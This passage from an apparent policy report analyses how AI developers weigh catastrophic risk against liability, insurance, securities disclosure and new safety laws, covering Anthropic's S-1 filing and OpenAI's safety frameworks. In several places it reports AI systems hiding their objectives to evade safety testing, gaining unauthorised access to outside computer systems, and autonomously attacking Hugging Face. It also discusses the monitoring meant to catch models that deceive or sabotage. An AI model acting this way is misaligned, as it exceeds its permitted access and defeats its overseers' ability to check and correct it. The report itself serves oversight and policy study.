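So far we have assumed that the developer pays for all the damage, but a company can pay no more than it has, and limited liability means its shareholders lose at most what they invested. Suppose the developer could pay $40 billion before going bankrupt, and a catastrophe did $1 trillion of harm. If the annual probability of that catastrophe is 0.5%, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the expected cost to the company is $200 million, or 4% of that. Any harm beyond $40 billion adds nothing to the company's score. Victims may also fail to prove that the model caused their losses, which would reduce the company's share further.

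Insurance could bring some of the missing harm back into the score. An insurer that covered it would charge the developer a yearly premium based on the insurer's own estimate of the danger, long before any catastrophe. But insurers don't sell cover on this scale. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in the same article that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anybody sold it. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) describes the market as fragmented. In a passage quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

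When insurance is scarce, a developer's risk register leaves out only the harm that the developer couldn't afford to pay for, which includes the worst catastrophes. If an uninsured developer causes $1 billion of damage and can afford to pay, it bears the whole loss, so the entry in its register should be larger than an insured company's.

### Do good registers already count harm to others?

A risk manager might reply that the register described above is just a bad one. Safety engineers have scored harm to people for decades. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), safety standards define the level of risk by the severity and likelihood of harm, without reference to its cost to the company. The severity scale of the UK's National Health Service, which Vatanpour and colleagues adapted for their test, runs from minimal injury to death, and COSO's impact scale has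 a health and safety column. A developer that followed these examples would not have made the mistake in the first table.

The reply describes good practice correctly, but there is less evidence that AI developers follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one provider that scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. The evaluation gives the provider 0% for defining its method precisely, partly because readers can't tell how it sets the component scores. The detailed formula calculates severity by adding how long a hazard lasts to how suddenly it begins, so it leaves out the number of people hurt. Hazards that are easier to detect also score lower. Krisper objects to the same feature in an older engineering method and questions whether being detectable makes a hazard any less severe.

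Even a careful developer would find the estimates hard to make. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls risk modelling for frontier AI "nascent" compared with other safety-critical sectors, and notes that past data are sparse or absent for rare, severe events. The developer would have to rely on expert judgement, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the grid may favour, consciously or not, estimates that attract less scrutiny from management.

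Even when a company scores harm to others, it can be hard to rank that harm against a fine. According to the standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, users find it difficult to compare levels of risk across different categories of consequence. For example, a safety team can keep an excellent list of hazards scored in deaths, but the executives who set budgets may be looking at a different list scored in dollars.

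## What do AI companies tell investors about regulation?

Companies that sell shares to the US public have to publish a list of their risks. This list resembles the executives' list more than the safety team's, because it describes harm to the company. The fullest example from a frontier developer is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026, before the company first sold shares to the public. The filing names dangers to humanity, but it mostly explains how they could harm Anthropic, often by leading to regulation. US rules require this framing, so it is poor evidence of how Anthropic keeps its risk register, though the specific dangers described are better evidence of what the company knows.

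### What counts as a risk factor

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the contents of filings, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky, and to explain how each risk affects the company or its securities. It discourages warnings that would fit any business, and a company that includes them must put them at the end. If the risk factors take up more than fifteen pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

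"Material" here means material to investors. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how probable the event is and how large it would be relative to the company. These two factors resemble the likelihood and impact scores in a risk register, except that the impact is always on the company.

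A danger to the public therefore becomes a risk factor only if it can also hurt the company. Suppose a model helped someone poison a city's water, and nobody could ever trace the help back to the developer. The deaths would clearly be a safety risk, but investors would have little to worry about. The deaths would become material if victims could sue, customers could leave or legislators could react. Regulation is one of the main ways that harm to the public can hurt shareholders, so a securities lawyer has a reason to mention it in almost any warning about safety.

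### How the filing became public

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential first draft on 1 June 2026 and amended it five times before publication, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. During its review, SEC staff may ask a company to say more about its risks. Anthropic may have written some of its warnings in response to such requests, although The National Law Review cautions that companies also change their drafts for other reasons.

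Journalists saw a version of the prospectus, the part of the filing meant for investors, before Anthropic published it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that risks took up 80 of that version's 261 pages. In the published version, they took up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

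Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to add its third-quarter results. It listed on 19 November at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The risk factors now have legal consequences they lacked in draft, because people who bought shares relying on the filing could sue if it misled them.

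### From hazard to loss

Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In the passage Boston 25 News quotes, Anthropic says this could damage its business by making "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely. It lists accidents and regulators' responses together as risks to the company. Anthropic doesn't mention anyone outside the company in that sentence, although a safety incident at a frontier developer could hurt many people.

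Another passage deals with emergent capabilities, which are abilities that nobody planned for a model to have. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic as saying that it may not discover them until customers are already using the model. They could lead to safety incidents or require the company to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". In a risk register, a safety team and a finance team would record the same cause and event but different consequences, since the safety team would record what the model could do to people before the company withdrew it. The New Republic omits some words after "safety incidents", so the full sentence may list other consequences.

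CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors it may face lawsuits over harm its models cause and may not have enough insurance, partly because insurers have no history of writing such policies. The danger is much larger than in the previous two examples, since an accident may be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, but the consequence Anthropic states is a bill it would have to pay itself.

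International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic's summary of risk factors also includes insufficient insurance and misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. The summary is limited to two pages, so a company must choose among dozens of warnings, and its choices are the closest thing in the filing to a ranking. Anthropic apparently considers misaligned models one of its more important risks, at least for investors.

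### Does Anthropic tell investors about the danger itself?

In the most quoted passage of its filing, Anthropic says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relays a report by Politico, says that Anthropic refers to warnings from researchers and policymakers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company acknowledges the same concern "within our organization". A company that cites policymakers' warnings as a reason to take a danger seriously is treating them as evidence, if only in passing.

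In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, argues that these passages are too weak. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and plays down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, reads the filing as a more serious admission. He told CBS News that Anthropic asks investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

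Both readings have some support in the text. Nolan quotes a sentence in which Anthropic says that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order", without mentioning any harm to the company. Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline as a result. This disclosure concerns the reliability of the tests on which the company's safety framework depends, which makes it much more specific than a general warning that AI is dangerous.

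In a Fortune opinion piece, Bhaskar Chakravorti criticised how Anthropic describes risk. According to UA.News' *Bhaskar Chakravorti urges Anthropic to file AI public risk statement*, he counted 69,800 words of risk factors in a 240,000-word document and found that they mostly describe harms as potential costs to Anthropic and its shareholders. This is still the general pattern. He says Anthropic mentions excessive trust in AI systems once and does not discuss workers losing their skills. It does concede, in words that the New Republic quotes, that nobody fully understands how regular use affects "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior". A worker who slowly forgets how to do a job is unlikely to sue Anthropic or prompt a recall, so a list of costs to the company can easily leave this harm out.

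Chakravorti proposes that AI companies publish a separate public risk statement. It would cover how people use the products, who might be hurt, who is responsible and how victims can seek compensation. SB 53 already requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't require the developer to explain how victims can seek compensation, and it doesn't cover gradual harms such as the loss of skills.

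### Regulation after someone else's accident

Regulation could hurt Anthropic even if its own models never harm anyone. Boston 25 News quotes a warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". If the incident happened at a competitor, a risk register would list it as the cause and the new law as the event, and Anthropic's own safeguards would not make that law less likely.

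The warning is plausible, because the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led to a lawsuit by California and contributed to the European Commission's first requests for information. However, *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, notes that Anthropic has reported four incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during security evaluations.

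Anthropic comes close to saying that its business depends on its competitors' safety, which would give it a financial reason to want rules that bind them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic cannot fully reduce by itself. A statute that imposed those measures on everyone would be a control on that risk. But in the passages that journalists have quoted, regulation after an accident appears only as a threat to the business. Sweeping rules could be both a control and a threat, since they might make a competitor's accident less likely and also raise Anthropic's costs.

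### Backlash against safety positions

Anthropic also warns that its opinions could provoke the government and lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). According to Newsbeast, the company lists investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in public procurement and visa decisions that could affect its staff. Newsbeast also reports that Anthropic says its executives' statements have already drawn criticism from influential politicians, industry representatives and regulators. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic expects that failing to take a position on a sensitive issue could also cause a backlash.

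Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company bases this warning on actions it has already faced. Its prospectus cites the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the Commerce Department's temporary export restrictions on two of its models.

"Regulatory risk" in the filing covers two very different kinds of government action. A legislature may restrict AI because a model has hurt people, or because it has heard good evidence that one might. An official may also punish a company for what its chief executive said. The company can learn something about the danger of its products from a sweeping law passed after an accident, but almost nothing from selective enforcement against a critic of the government. The distinction hardly matters to investors, because both kinds of action reduce the value of their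 shares. But if a company copied the investors' category into its risk register, the people who estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe would have to separate the two kinds again.

The backlash warning also implies that a company could lose money by talking about danger. It may lose a government contract for telling the public that its products could kill people. A finance department that records this loss but not the benefit of an informed public would advise the company to say less.

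### Why fines are a small part of the story

In NDTV Profit's general summary, Anthropic warns that AI rules are changing quickly in many jurisdictions, which makes the development, deployment and sale of AI uncertain. NDTV Profit, Boston 25 News and CBS News don't mention the EU AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act in their accounts of the risks. Anthropic's 335-page document may still mention them, but the company's revenue helps explain why fines under these laws would not be the main news for an investor.

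Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to the Tech Portal, or about $184 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, in about eight minutes, and $3 million, the RAISE Act's maximum for a repeated violation, in less than half an hour. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be much larger, about $1 billion on the $33.24 billion of revenue from the first nine months of 2026.

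Losing the right to sell would cost much more than most fines. If a government made Anthropic withdraw all its models for a week, the company would lose about $1.3 billion in revenue at the third-quarter rate. This nearly happened in June, when the Commerce Department imposed its restrictions and Anthropic disabled the two affected models for all customers, Reuters reports. Many of Anthropic's costs would continue during a withdrawal. It has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion is due within twelve months. NDTV Profit notes that its infrastructure costs are largely fixed while its revenue depends on use.

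These figures make "regulatory intervention" a reasonable phrase for an investor document. They also cast some doubt on the idea that companies see a new law chiefly as a source of fines. For a developer of this size, the largest financial threat from a safety law is an order to stop, which a government is more likely to give if it believes a model is dangerous. A finance team that worried about such an order, rather than only looking up the maximum fine, would have a reason to ask the safety team how dangerous the models are.

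### Other companies' filings

Risk disclosures are easiest to compare by length, but length doesn't show how seriously a company takes AI. SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. Boston 25 News counts 38 pages of risk factors in a SpaceX filing of more than 250 pages. That is at most about 15% of the filing, roughly half of Anthropic's share. SpaceX's risk factors also have to cover its rocket and satellite businesses, and a short warning can be more candid than a long one.

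OpenAI confidentially filed draft listing documents in June, which the public cannot read unless the company proceeds with a listing. The Los Angeles Times reported at the end of September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that it would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been public for years and must include risk factors in their annual reports, known as 10-Ks. The best evidence on 10-Ks in general comes from *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which describes itself as the first large-scale systematic analysis of the AI risks they disclose. The share of companies mentioning an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in the 2024 filings. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Companies also paid growing attention to what the paper calls societal risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud and the technical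 limits of AI systems.

This order fits the idea that companies notice the rule before the harm, but the study can't establish that. Most companies that file a 10-K use AI rather than build frontier models, and a bank with a chatbot has good reason to worry more about a lawsuit than about a pandemic. The category of societal risks is also broader than safety risk, since it includes technical limits that may only annoy a customer. The 43% figure counts any mention of AI, so a company that writes one sentence about it counts as much as a company that writes ninety pages.

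The study found that many of the disclosures were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk, a weakness the SEC had also criticised. A company that writes "new AI laws may increase our costs" has met the minimum without telling readers which law it means or what danger the law addresses.

### Lawyers wrote this

The main objection to drawing conclusions from these documents is that companies write them to limit their liability. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that it should have contained. Lawyers therefore include almost everything, because a missing warning could cost the company a great deal of money and an unnecessary one only adds a few lines of text. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News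 that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, and Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate.

The objection is largely right about the framing. If one developer scored hazards by the number of people they could kill and another scored them by expected fines, Item 105 would still require both to explain how each hazard affects the company, and their lawyers would write much the same sentences. A reader could not tell from those sentences which developer they came from.

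Anthropic's other statements support this. In a letter to prospective shareholders in the same filing, the founders say that they started the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe and will "remain under human control". He added that the company would not give in to business or political pressure. These statements are partly meant to attract investors and customers who value safety. But the company described the same dangers as harm to the world or as harm to its business depending on the type of document.

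The content of Anthropic's warnings is harder to dismiss. Fear of liability explains why the company would mention that its models might misbehave, but not how it learned that they have become better at concealing their objectives. That knowledge presumably came from people who test the models. A company also takes a legal risk if it presents a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened, and Anthropic gives investors some real cases. NDTV Profit mentions one from September 2025, in which Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty targets. After disclosing this, Anthropic could not plausibly claim that it did not know about the hazard.

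A company can know about a hazard without ranking it highly. A risk factor describes a hazard and sometimes the controls on it, but unlike a register entry, it doesn't include a score or an owner. An investor can therefore learn that Anthropic worries about regulation after a competitor's accident, but not whether anyone at Anthropic is responsible for watching for such accidents.

Investors might eventually demand more than risk factors. The Korea Times article suggests rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting and many public companies to have an auditor check them. Companies would have to do the same for critical safety controls. This would produce much better evidence than risk factors do, because an auditor would examine whether a control works. Without such a rule, Anthropic's new shareholders have little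 power to demand this evidence, because the founders hold 50.1% of the vote and, the Tech Portal reports, a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Other shareholders can sell their shares or sue.

It is easier for outsiders to track how the text changes, and they can already do this. The National Law Review compares a company's successive drafts to identify revisions that regulators may have prompted, and the same method would work on the risk factors in Anthropic's future annual reports. Suppose a state repealed its AI safety law. If Anthropic then deleted a warning about penalties and changed nothing else, it would have treated the law as a compliance matter, at least in what it told investors. If it added that competitors could now skip tests and that an accident had become more likely, it would have treated the law as a safety control. Lawyers would write either version, but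 someone inside the company would have to tell them that the danger had changed.

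## What did companies change when the laws took effect?

Anthropic describes how it manages catastrophic risk in two documents, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for the law, and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023 and which it calls voluntary. It announced the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI split its documents in a similar way five months later. Both companies' new documents mostly restate older practices in legal terms, and there is little public evidence that the laws led to new safety work.

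### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do in each area, and describes safeguards, the protection of model weights and incident response. These subjects closely match the list in SB 53. Anthropic says much of the framework evolved from practices the company had followed for years.

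Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since February, also addresses catastrophic risk but covers more than the law does. It includes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, a section on external review of the company's risk reports, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The documents differ most in what happens when Anthropic breaks or changes a promise. Under SB 53, Anthropic can face penalties for breaking the compliance framework and must publish changes to it. Anthropic sets its own rules for changing the scaling policy, and it rewrote the policy two months after publishing the compliance framework. It says the policy will reflect what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

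A company can have a good reason to keep its voluntary safety policy separate from its legal framework, because doing so could stop lawyers from cutting the policy down to the legal minimum. Suppose a safety team wants to promise a monthly test for a new danger. If the promise is in the legal framework, one missed month could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, so a lawyer would probably suggest "periodic" tests instead. In a voluntary policy, the team can promise monthly tests and explain itself if it misses one.

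But it also leaves the more ambitious promise without the law's protection. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers can't quietly abandon their commitments once models become more capable or competition grows, though the law does this only for commitments that a developer puts in its legal document.

### What OpenAI put in its legal document

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. It said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Comparing the two documents shows what OpenAI moved into a legal document and what it left out.

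| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most severe risks | Meeting SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice |
| Size of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| Main risk categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
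| If a model reaches the top cyber threshold | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Who oversees the document | Safety Advisory Group, with a board committee above it | Legal function, with the same committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish company above it |

Much of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats its earlier *Preparedness Framework* (2025) under new labels. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the earlier policy's High and Critical thresholds reappear almost word for word as Tier 2 and Tier 3.

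The legal document is more demanding in some respects. An accident that killed 200 people would fall below the older framework's definition of severe harm but well within the legal document's. OpenAI also added harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories of the EU code must assess. However, it set no thresholds for manipulation, called its approach "exploratory", and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI now writes about this danger because of the code, but the document doesn't show how much new research, if any, the company did on it.

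The legal document leaves out two of the strictest promises in the older one: to halt development at the Critical threshold, and to require safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capability widely inside the company. OpenAI may have left them out to limit its legal exposure under SB 53. It may also have seen no need to repeat them, since it says that the two frameworks together describe its practices.

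The newer framework also gives OpenAI's lawyers the unusual job of overseeing its updates. The yearly assessment depends on factors they consider, including changes in model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. So a lawyer may have to learn that a danger has grown before the document changes. Safety staff can propose updates, which reduces this problem if they and the lawyers communicate.

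OpenAI relied on its voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in at least one important decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, cites the framework for the company's judgement that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. This is only one case, but it shows that the legal document had not replaced the safety policy in that decision.

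The law can still apply to a policy that a company calls voluntary. State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in August that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law, over the Hugging Face attack. In a later lawsuit, California makes a similar argument about the company's internal policies. If a court accepts that argument, breaking a promise in a voluntary policy could cost a developer more than breaking one in its SB 53 framework.

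### Who signed the EU code

Companies had to decide more publicly whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, because the European Commission publishes a list of signatories. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. By the time the first 26 companies signed, Meta had already announced that it would not, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta was still not on the list in September 2026.

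The known incentives to sign the EU code of practice were mostly regulatory. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises signatories "increased trust". Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Even a company that saw the Act purely as a compliance risk would have had reason to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic harm.

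A refusal to sign the code is also hard to interpret. Meta still has to comply with the Act, and a company could refuse because it dislikes the paperwork, the copyright rules or the Commission's authority. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so a refusal could have had political advantages as well.

xAI's partial signature reveals slightly more. The company accepted the chapter that deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. A developer that saw systemic risk as the most objectionable part of the code would have done the opposite. But xAI may simply have found the safety chapter cheaper to follow, and its signature doesn't show how well it follows it.

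The code and SB 53 also cover different risks. SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation, and Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework doesn't mention it. Anthropic must still assess that risk because it signed the code. A company that builds its risk register from laws and codes would add a risk when it signs a code and might drop it when it withdraws, even if its models hadn't changed.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

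The first public test of a framework under SB 53 began with a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report published with the model, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out.

The Preparedness Framework's requirements for models with High cyber capability include safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use. These should protect the company from a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research. The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the complaint, said that OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place. Nolan reports that the group believes SB 53 made the framework's commitments legally binding, and that breaking one would therefore break the law.

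OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, because the requirement did not apply. It wrote in the system card that the safeguards were needed only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

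The system card also reports that OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but asynchronously, so actions were not checked in real time. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not protect against harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report for internal use. The two sides therefore agreed more about the state of the safeguards than their public statements suggest, and mostly disagreed about how to read a table.

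That table describes risks in one column and lists the safeguards OpenAI requires in another. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, in a passage about models that could get around OpenAI's controls. The safeguards column requires misalignment safeguards without that condition, so someone who reads only that column will conclude that the model needed them. Reading the whole row may lead to OpenAI's own view, that it requires them only where that particular risk exists.

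Another table in the same framework counts slightly against OpenAI. It suggests a misalignment safeguards report for a model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any of the main risk categories. If the cybersecurity requirement also depended on autonomy, it would add little to this general rule. But the table lists only "potential" responses, so it doesn't settle the question.

The text was already ambiguous in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that month, says the cybersecurity row "probably" requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. This suggests that OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity in February, but the company had ten months before the release to correct the text.

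Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model was autonomous. The company had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI says the model's performance in simulated attacks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours, but it solved none of the multi-stage challenges in one outside benchmark.

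OpenAI applied its safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out dangerous cyber capability, but it did not apply its safeguards against misalignment because it said it did not yet have evidence of autonomous capability. A consistent precautionary rule would have required both sets of safeguards. The strongest defence of OpenAI is that it had also seen no sign that the model was inclined to sabotage or escape, although this evidence came partly from monitoring that OpenAI called inadequate for a formal report.

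Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, considered the wording clear. He said OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its plan, or updated the plan before the release. Whether a developer changes its framework or only clarifies it matters under SB 53, because the developer must publish and justify a material change but can argue that a clarification changes nothing.

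California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan (2026) wrote about the dispute again in July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, and reported no official finding. The state's November lawsuit concerns the Hugging Face attack.

By July the argument about autonomy had become harder for OpenAI to make, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Other experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold, at which the framework requires a halt. But the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the ones used in the attack might not have been severe enough to meet it.

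These disputes began over whether OpenAI would notice in time if a model it used internally tried to sabotage its work. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law by departing from what it wrote, so both sides have a reason to argue about the text instead. The law also rewards vague drafting, because critics can check whether a company kept a promise of "real-time monitoring of all internal use", while a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is easier for its lawyers to defend.

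SB 53 raised the stakes of the dispute because the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of violating the law as well as breaking a promise. But Johnston thinks the law demands very little, since developers choose their own safety plans and can change them when necessary.

### New safety work or new paperwork?

The changes were likely to be modest, because the laws resemble what companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026 and finds the same four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The state bills that became law followed industry practice, while the more demanding ones failed. In July 2025, for example, legislators added to SB 53 a duty to retain an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final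 version.

A developer that already had the four measures could comply mainly by rewriting its documents. Anthropic made a similar point when it described SB 53 as formalising practices that responsible developers already follow. On this view, the law is useful mainly because it keeps developers following those practices, an effect that would barely show in a comparison of the months before and after January 2026.

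CSIS compares the rules with each other and doesn't grade companies. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, compares Anthropic's scaling policy with OpenAI's two frameworks, but focuses mainly on how such documents turn a concern about a capability into a public claim. Neither work measures whether a company became safer after the laws took effect. To measure that, a reviewer would have to apply the same criteria to the old and new frameworks, then check which tests the company ran, what the results were, and whether it ever delayed a release because of them.

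We can't answer those questions from the text of a framework, partly because a company can produce one without doing much else. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the safety chapter of the EU code. It contains sample language and placeholders, and anyone may copy it. A small developer could use it to learn what a serious safety programme involves, but the framework it then published might look much the same as one from a careless developer that had only filled in the blanks.

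Several passages in OpenAI's newer framework could describe either kind of change. The company says it will decide every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models, and that it checks each safety incident against the legal criteria for reporting. The six-month decision could lead staff to test a model again and find a new danger, or to record that nothing has changed. The incident check adds to a response plan that also covers incidents the law doesn't require OpenAI to report, but the framework doesn't show how much of that plan existed before the laws.

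The clearest example of new safety work came after an accident, the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that tighter security for training and evaluating its models had required "substantial engineering work". Engineers were changing the systems that contain the models rather than describing them to a regulator. But OpenAI cited its test results and its voluntary framework to explain its decision about Astra, so the case is poor evidence that SB 53 or the EU AI Act caused the improvement.

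The attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relays a report by Politico. OpenAI's legal framework has a similar gap. Its risk assessment process applies to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases, and one of the two models in the attack was unreleased.

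In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Critics noted that OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after the governor signed it. One journalist suggested that the company could benefit by advertising how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down. Calvin also criticised parts of the request but welcomed it because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to policymakers.

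OpenAI did not say at the time whether it would monitor models during training if California left the law unchanged. Doing so without the amendment would be a response to the danger, while waiting for the amendment would treat monitoring as a legal duty, even though the attack has already shown why it is needed.

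## Does attention to compliance crowd out attention to the danger?

Crowding out happens when attention to a rule displaces attention to the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A safety team has limited hours, so a researcher who has to write a quarterly summary for California has less time to test models. But a legal duty can also get the team more staff and more influence over releases. Research from other industries supports both effects, and the best measurements, from workplace inspections, favour the rules. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether a company can satisfy a rule without reducing the danger.

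### Managing the blame

In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), the accounting professor Michael Power distinguishes primary from secondary risk. An auditor's primary risk is that a client's accounts are wrong. The secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money and reputation as a result. Power argues that organisations of all kinds are putting more and more effort into secondary risk.

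After a scandal, the public wants somebody to answer for failures. Organisations respond with internal controls that leave a paper trail and make a named person responsible for each step. Employees know others can judge them by that trail, so they put effort into being seen to follow the process. They become, in Power's words, "increasingly distracted from first order risk issues". Each employee behaves rationally, and each rule may be reasonable by itself, so nobody has much reason to stop.

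Power writes that university references for students became blander and less informative as their writers grew more cautious. He also reports that the press expected accountants and lawyers to flood the British authorities with money-laundering reports, mainly to protect themselves. A frontier developer's lawyers could similarly report every doubtful event to California. This would protect the company from a penalty for failing to report, but officials might overlook a serious event among the many reports.

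His account also explains why managers might give a small penalty more attention than its size deserves. Even a financially trivial regulatory fine can lead to press coverage and lawsuits, which managers worry about. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would add very little to a company's expected costs, but executives might worry a great deal about a headline reporting that the company broke a safety law.

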